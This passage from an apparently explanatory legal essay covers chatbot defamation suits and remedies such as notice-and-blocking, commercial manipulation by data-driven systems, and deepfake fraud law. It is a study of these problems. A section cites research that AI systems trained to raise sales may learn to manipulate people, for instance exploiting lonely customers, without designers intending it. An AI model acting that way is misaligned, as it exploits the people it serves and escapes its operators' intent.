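Riehl would not be liable either, because asking a question isn't publishing an accusation and he did not pass on the answer. If he had instructed ChatGPT to write a story calling Walters an embezzler, he would have supplied the accusation himself, and OpenAI would have had a better claim to immunity for that part of the text. If he had printed the false summary, he would have been a speaker too, and attributing it to ChatGPT would have protected him no more than attributing a repeated accusation to any other source.

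Reporters may well repeat an AI system's errors. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert (2025) imagines a reporter who asks an AI system about a college football player and prints, without checking, its statement that the player was arrested on suspicion of drunk driving. The system has confused two players. The reporter and the AI company could both be at fault. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) reports that legal experts think developers, platforms and users could all face liability, depending on how far people were involved.

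In *AI in the Courtroom*, Jabotinsky and Lavi (2025) discuss accuracy and accountability among the concerns about legal AI, and reject replacing judges and litigators with it. In their author note, they disclose that ChatGPT helped check the article's spelling and grammar, and they "take ultimate responsibility" for the text. Their statement applies only to their own article, but the common law also holds people responsible for a chatbot's words when they publish them.

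Lavi's reasoning also applies to a company that builds somebody else's model into its own product. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its search engine Bing had mixed up his biography with that of a man with a nearly identical name who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. By Lavi's reasoning, Microsoft's decision to show AI summaries to people searching for a name should count against it, whoever built the model. No court has ruled on this point in Battle's case, which a federal court in Maryland sent to arbitration in October 2024, according to BCLP.

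### What changes after a warning

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025, alleging that its AI had falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and kept doing so for months after he complained. The Daily Upside (2025) reports that he and Meta settled that August on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on the claim.

Starbuck's allegations avoid the main weakness in Walters's case. Actual malice normally depends on a newspaper's state of mind when it prints a story, so a complaint the next day comes too late to prove it. But a chatbot produces a new answer for each user. If Meta's staff knew on Monday that the accusation was false and the system repeated it on Friday, they had that knowledge before the new publication.

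The legal scholar Eugene Volokh relies on notice in this way in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He argues that a court may find actual malice when a company knows its system is producing a particular defamatory falsehood and does not block it. Lavi cites this argument and endorses Volokh's remedy, "notice-and-blocking", in which the company sets up a way to receive reports of false output and stops its system from repeating it.

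Her endorsement is a little surprising, because in 2021 she rejected liability for platforms that ignore complaints about users' posts. She does not discuss the difference, but it makes sense because a chatbot company, unlike a network that hosts a parent's post, can check whether its system had any source for the conviction. If it finds none, it can block the answer without suppressing anybody's speech.

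Still, a complaint does not prove that a statement is false. Politicians often deny true accusations, and a company that blocked every disputed statement would let them remove their real criminal convictions from its chatbot's answers. Courts could therefore require the company to block an accusation only if it cannot find a reliable source for it. A company that looked for a source, found none and let the chatbot keep repeating the accusation would struggle to deny that it was reckless.

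Few rulings have followed *Walters*. In June 2026, Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* described the early lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Meta as struggling, especially where the company had issued disclaimers or the plaintiff could not prove harm. A Minnesota case may be a better test. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google over an AI search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The Daily Upside considers its damages much easier to prove than those in the celebrity cases.

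### How many errors should the law forgive?

Volokh would also let a private person with provable losses sue a company for designing its system negligently, even if the company had no notice of the defamatory statement. The law firm Werksmans lists precautions from this debate, including double-checking output and checking quotations. Checking quotations is a good place to start because a program can search for the exact words that a chatbot attributes to a newspaper and remove them if they do not appear anywhere, without having to decide whether the accusation is true. Another precaution is to withdraw an old model once a much more reliable one is available. Werksmans adds that continuing to offer the old one for free could itself be negligent.

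In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) would give developers more room for mistakes. They would require developers to warn users how common hallucinations are and to keep records of searches for a limited time so that victims can prove harm. A developer that did both would count as a distributor, like a bookshop. Lidsky and Daves would treat users who negligently spread a hallucination like incompetent or unscrupulous journalists who rely on a bad source.

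Comparing an AI company to a bookshop is generous to the company, because a bookshop does not write its books. The comparison makes more sense as a compromise about fault. A developer cannot read every answer before its customer does, so it will seldom have reason to know of a hallucination until somebody complains. Lidsky and Daves therefore reach similar results to Volokh and Lavi in cases like Starbuck's. They differ over a person defamed before anyone has complained. Volokh and Lavi would ask whether a better design would have prevented the error, while the distributor rule would usually protect the company.

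The duty to warn also conflicts with the reasoning in *Walters*. If a warning means that no reasonable user can take the output as fact, a developer that gives one has a complete defence and will never need the distributor rule. The proposal works only if courts treat warnings as part of reasonable care and do not use them to determine what the words mean.

### Correcting, blocking and paying

Correction may suit chatbots better than newspapers. A newspaper does not know who read a false story, but a chatbot company with records could find the users who saw the false claim of a conviction and send each of them a correction. Lidsky and Daves propose keeping records to help prove harm, and the same records could be used to send corrections. This would reduce users' privacy, since the company would have to store their conversations for longer and search them for somebody else's name. Without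 such records, the teacher may never learn how many parents saw the accusation.

Blocking a false answer prevents further harm but is technically harder than deleting a post, because the answer isn't stored as a sentence that an engineer can remove, and the model may produce it again in different words. The crude solution is to block the person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been to prison for bribery. Blocking his name protects him from the falsehood, but it also prevents ChatGPT from discussing his work and affects everyone else called Brian Hood. A narrower filter would block the name only when it appears with the accusation, but would miss more of the rewordings.

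Blocking also depends on who runs the model. In November 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote that Google's Gemma had falsely accused her of crimes. Google withdrew Gemma from its public testing site, but anyone can download the model and run a copy, and Google cannot filter what those copies produce. For models like this, notice has to go to whoever runs the copy, since the developer can fix only the next version.

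Neither remedy compensates the teacher for pupils who have already left. Damages do, but in the United States a private plaintiff who proves only negligence must usually show actual loss if the matter is of public concern. Families who stay away rarely explain why, and a chatbot's answer leaves no public trace linking their decision to the falsehood. Wolf River can at least show cancelled contracts. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and then rejects them without explanation, the applicant probably cannot prove anything, even if the AI company had ignored a warning.

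## What should the law do about AI manipulation and deepfakes?

Nobody intended to deceive anyone when ChatGPT generated the false accusation against Mark Walters, but Lavi's two main articles on AI mostly concern intentional influence and deception. *Manipulating, Lying, and Engineering the Future* (2023) discusses companies that use what they know about people to influence their purchases. *Seeing is Believing?* (2026), which Lavi wrote with Hadar Jabotinsky, a scholar of law and economics, discusses deepfakes in financial markets, including those that criminals use to steal money.

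### Persuasion, manipulation and lies

Lavi accepts influence in general, since markets and politics depend on it. She objects when companies treat people as instruments and use data about them to steer them into choices that may harm them. She thinks manipulation takes too many forms to ban outright, and that trying to could undermine free markets and free speech. Most of her rules therefore address lies and misrepresentations, which are a narrower category.

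Suppose a shop wants to sell a $90 raincoat. If it truthfully tells a customer that the coat is waterproof and lets her decide, it persuades her. If the coat leaks, it has lied. If the shop has learned from her data that she spends carelessly when she is lonely, and sends the truthful advertisement late on such an evening, it manipulates her without a false word. (The example is invented.)

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in a person's thinking or emotions to steer their decision towards the manipulator's own ends. They call this hidden influence, and the definition fits the lonely customer. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to the person's judgement, and coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives. They argue that manipulation often involves deception but doesn't have to, and that only some nudges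 are manipulative.

One of their cases is Uber, which sent messages to drivers who tried to log off. A driver might be told they were $10 away from making $330. The message may well be true, so a rule against lying would not cover it, but it exploits people's preoccupation with goals, even arbitrary ones. It is also hard to say exactly what Uber hid. The driver can read the message and may guess that Uber wants more cars on the road. Uber hides only its reason for choosing that figure at that moment, and a driver who knew the reason might still keep driving.

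Definitions of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's aims are hard to apply to software that learns. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), we cannot rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. A system trained only to increase sales could learn that lonely customers buy more, even if nobody at the shop had thought of it. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, avoids this problem by defining manipulation by its effect. Under this definition, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under better conditions for deciding. A court using that test would not have to find intent, but it would have to work out what the customer would otherwise have chosen.

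### What data and connected devices add

Lavi argues that digital influence differs from face-to-face selling in scope, scale and depth, because companies can collect behavioural data continuously and target each person separately. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, describes how data aggregators pool people's movements, searches and clicks, and how the results can reveal that someone is in financial distress, having a health crisis or fighting an addiction, all weaknesses that advertisers value.

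Connected devices extend data collection into the home. Jabotinsky and Lavi (2022), in *The Eye in the Sky Delivers (and Influences) What You Buy*, imagine a delivery drone that photographs a customer's wardrobe or dinner table through the window, and a platform that then sends personalised advertisements when the customer is most susceptible. Virtual worlds could almost eliminate the delay between watching and influencing. *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* analyses them with control theory, the engineering study of systems that measure, adjust and measure again, as a thermostat does. An AI-controlled avatar could see a customer hesitate, change its pitch and check the customer's reaction.

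According to Lavi, manipulation can lead people to make purchases that leave them worse off, and can damage their autonomy, their future development, their free speech and democracy. There is better evidence of what companies can do than of how much their manipulation affects people. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook replied that the report was misleading and that it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. Even if the newspaper was right, the document does not show how many teenagers bought something they would not otherwise have bought.

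Existing US law covers little of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices, but the raincoat advertisement deceives nobody. To call it unfair, the agency would have to show a substantial injury that the customer could not reasonably have avoided, and buying a coat that she can return is unlikely to qualify. Privacy law doesn't solve the problem either, since Jabotinsky and Lavi find that it lags well behind what a drone can observe and combine.

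The European Union has gone further than Lavi thinks possible, though only for part of the problem. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because of the harm requirement, the ban doesn't cover ordinary advertising, and it wouldn't cover the raincoat example either.

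### Lavi's remedies for manipulation

Lavi would regulate only "powerful commercial speakers", a term from earlier scholarship for companies with a large advantage over their listeners. These companies would owe customers a duty to avoid false information and a duty to disclose contextual elements of their advertisements, which could include who paid for the message or why this customer received it. A public agency, most naturally the FTC in the United States, would enforce both duties.

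Customers would also get a new claim for compensation if a powerful company infringed their autonomy by lying about a product or leaving out a required disclosure. Presumably a customer could recover something even if the product was worth what she paid. Lavi would also limit how long companies may retain data for commercial purposes, so that they cannot tie people to their past decisions. The drone article adds a duty of loyalty for platforms that operate drones, which broadly means that they may not use people's data against those people's interests.

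These remedies work best against lies, which the law already treats as wrong, but the shop in the raincoat example has told none. A notice explaining why the customer received the advertisement might put her on guard, if she read it. A limit on how long companies keep data would delete the record of last year's lonely evenings but might leave this week's, and Uber needs only the current shift's earnings to write its message. The duty of loyalty addresses the wrong most directly because it concerns the company's purpose in using the data, but Lavi and Jabotinsky propose it for drone operators, not for every shop. Zarsky's *Privacy and Manipulation in the Digital Age* (2019) gives reasons why legal intervention against manipulation should be limited at best, and Lavi, his former doctoral student, has kept her proposal fairly limited.

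### Would the remedies survive the First Amendment?

Lavi argues that her rules would promote free expression and do not conflict with the First Amendment. The case law supports some of them much better than others. (Matching each remedy to the cases below is an inference.)

The ban on false advertising is the safest under the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about winning a military medal, but *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that this protection does not cover falsehoods that directly cause harm, such as fraud and defamation. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) explains that commercial advertising also has less protection than other speech, especially when it is false or misleading.

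Requiring disclosure is a little riskier. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can make advertisers include factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. A line naming the sponsor should qualify, but one admitting that the advertisement exploits loneliness probably would not, because the company would dispute it.

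Lavi's limit on keeping data faces the most awkward precedent. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. Lavi's limit would cover every industry, but it would still single out commercial purposes. A limit on keeping data for any purpose would be easier to defend, but it would interfere with useful work far more.

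The trend in the courts is also against her. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) describes judges giving commercial speech the protection they once reserved for political and religious speech, and criticises the precedents behind this as dubious. The compensation claim could also fail in federal court, where people seeking damages have had to show a concrete injury since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), even when a statute gives them the right to sue. Someone who paid money because of a lie can show one, but someone who missed a disclosure and is happy with the coat may not be able to.

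### Why Jabotinsky and Lavi reject a single rule for deepfakes

Deepfakes can restore a lost voice, animate a painting or help people shop online. Harmful deepfakes reach their victims in different ways. In 2023, a fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon affected financial markets, according to the New York State Bar Association. The picture was public, so others could show that it was false and a platform could delete it. In a Hong Kong case reported by Fortune (2024), scammers impersonated a company's chief financial officer and other staff on a video call, and a finance worker paid out $25 million. Only the victim saw the call, and there was no post for a platform to delete.

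Jabotinsky and Lavi therefore propose different remedies for the two situations. They would improve content moderation on social media while protecting free speech, because a deepfake there may be satire or art. They call for new security standards and verification mechanisms against targeted scams. In 2020, the Carnegie Endowment similarly distinguished attempts to sway mass opinion from "point-to-point" deception of a particular target. It also suggested that financial deepfakes may in some ways be easier to combat than political ones, because the law has more tools against financial crime.

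Some scams use both routes. CTech describes fraudsters who buy thinly traded shares cheaply, post fake videos of economists and investors to push up the price, and then sell. Moderation is easier to justify here than for a disputed accusation, because the person shown can confirm that the endorsement is fake. If the platform took money to promote the video, Lavi's 2021 rule on targeted advertising would weaken its immunity. A federal court in California took a similar approach in 2024, when it let the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest pursue claims against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. Meta's advertising tools may have helped to create those advertisements.

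### The laws now in force

Jabotinsky and Lavi argue that existing deepfake legislation is ill-suited to narrow, targeted scams. This is largely consistent with a finding by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) that US deepfake laws have mainly addressed sexual content, election manipulation and the exploitation of celebrity performances. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, addresses sexual content. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California statutes on election deepfakes, one because of Section 230 and the other under the First Amendment.

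Washington and Pennsylvania addressed the problem more directly in 2025 by making it a crime to use a deepfake to defraud someone. Those laws cover phone scams that use a cloned voice, but police still have to find the caller. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would set up a task force on these scams but would not give victims a right to sue.

European rules leave similar gaps. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but fraudsters will not comply. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures against fraudulent content. Lui and Miglionico point out in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that the Act does not make platforms directly liable to the people who were defrauded.

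### Suing the makers of the tools

In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) look for a defendant whom victims can find and who can pay. The person who made the deepfake usually meets neither condition, and Section 230 protects the platforms that spread it. The authors therefore turn to the companies that develop image and video generators, because these companies know about the harm, profit from the product and are best placed to change it.

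Their legal theory is design defect. Broadly, a product is defective if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design. To avoid liability, a company would have to add safeguards that stop people from using its product to create sexual deepfakes of identifiable people easily, anonymously and untraceably. Otherwise, it could have to compensate the victim for the harm or hand over its profits, which is useful when the victim's humiliation is hard to value in money.

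The proposal suits sexual deepfakes best. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite figures for their share of all deepfakes online that range from 90% to 98%. They accept that product liability may not cover political deepfakes, because the law protects political speech, but they expect the same safeguards to reduce those too. They do not analyse payment scams.

Extending their theory to cloned voices would be difficult. A request for a naked picture of a named classmate reveals its purpose, but a request for a voice to say "please pay the new supplier by noon" does not. A voice-cloning company would have to check consent instead, perhaps by having the voice's owner read out a new phrase. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, and courts are reluctant to extend it to purely financial losses. However, *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) mentions new California legislation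 that stops AI developers and users from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Lavi had already rejected that argument for recommendation algorithms.

### A cloned voice orders a bank transfer

Suppose a finance officer gets a telephone call from someone who sounds exactly like her chief executive. He wants $400,000 sent to a new supplier within the hour. The caller is a scammer. (The case is invented, and the precautions in the table illustrate the two approaches; they are not lists taken from the articles.)

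| Step | Security and verification | Liability for the toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| The scammer copies the executive's voice from an online interview | No effect | No effect |
| The scammer clones the voice | No effect | The tool demands proof of consent and records who used it |
| The scammer calls the officer | The officer hangs up and calls the executive on a number already on file | No effect |
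| The officer prepares the payment | A second employee must approve any new payee | No effect |
| The bank receives the order | The bank checks the payee's name and delays a large first payment | No effect |
| The money is gone | The banks try to freeze it | The company sues the toolmaker, whose records may identify the scammer |

The first step is almost impossible to prevent. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2025), 15 seconds of speech is enough to clone a voice, and most chief executives have said more than that in public. The table omits content moderation because the scammer never posts anything.

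Calling back is probably the most valuable precaution, since it works even if the officer is completely fooled, as she may well be. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite research in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting deepfakes, and raising their awareness did not help much. People did better with fake speech in another study they cite, at about 73%. But social pressure can keep the officer from calling back. Biometric Update quotes a warning that a believable executive voice can create enough urgency to get a payment through before any security control comes into play. A call-back rule therefore needs to apply to the chief executive too, and the officer must be able to refuse without risking her job.

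A standard also needs consequences for those who ignore it. If the officer sends the payment from her own account with her own password, the bank has received a genuine order from its customer, so US payment law usually leaves the loss with the company. Since October 2024, Britain has required the sending and receiving firms to share the cost of reimbursing people tricked into making transfers, up to £85,000. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a company that loses $400,000 would probably get nothing.

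### Who remains unprotected

Verification has a major advantage over toolmaker liability because it doesn't depend on where the fake came from. A scammer can download a voice-cloning model and run it without the developer's safeguards, much as anyone can run a copy of Google's Gemma. But verification doesn't help a schoolgirl whose classmates have made sexual images of her. She needs to have the images removed and to be compensated, and Gordon-Tapiero's proposal offers her more than Jabotinsky and Lavi's.

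Executives impersonated in deepfake fraud are easily overlooked as victims. Schiffrin and Marwick count reputational damage to the people impersonated among the harms of this fraud. Calling back to verify a request may save a company's money, but it doesn't help an economist whose face was used to sell worthless shares to thousands of strangers. The economist has something close to a defamation claim, but usually against an anonymous criminal. Families also lack the safeguards a company has. A grandparent who hears what sounds like a grandchild begging for bail money has no second employee to approve the payment, so protection has to come from the bank or from an agreed family password.

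Lui and Miglionico would spread responsibility among the deepfake's creator, the software developer, the platform and the financial firm. They would also require developers and platforms to get a licence before introducing their software, an approach Lavi rejected for recommendation algorithms in 2020. Sharing the loss makes victims more likely to find somebody able to pay, though a telephone scam may involve no platform. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a narrower version, under which a platform that leaves fraudulent content up after a warning would have to repay the payment firms that reimbursed the victims. In *Deepfake Torts* (2025), Kadri and West also consider liability for those who enable deepfakes, but conclude that private lawsuits will not be enough without further regulation.

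Nobody has good figures on deepfake fraud, so it is hard to judge how much any of these measures would save. Lui and Miglionico cite a 2024 survey by Regula, a company that sells identity checks, in which half of businesses had experienced audio or video deepfake fraud, with losses averaging nearly $450,000. A researcher quoted in Columbia Magazine says that there is no central source of data, that technology companies and their customers hold most of what exists, and that victims are often too embarrassed to report an attack.
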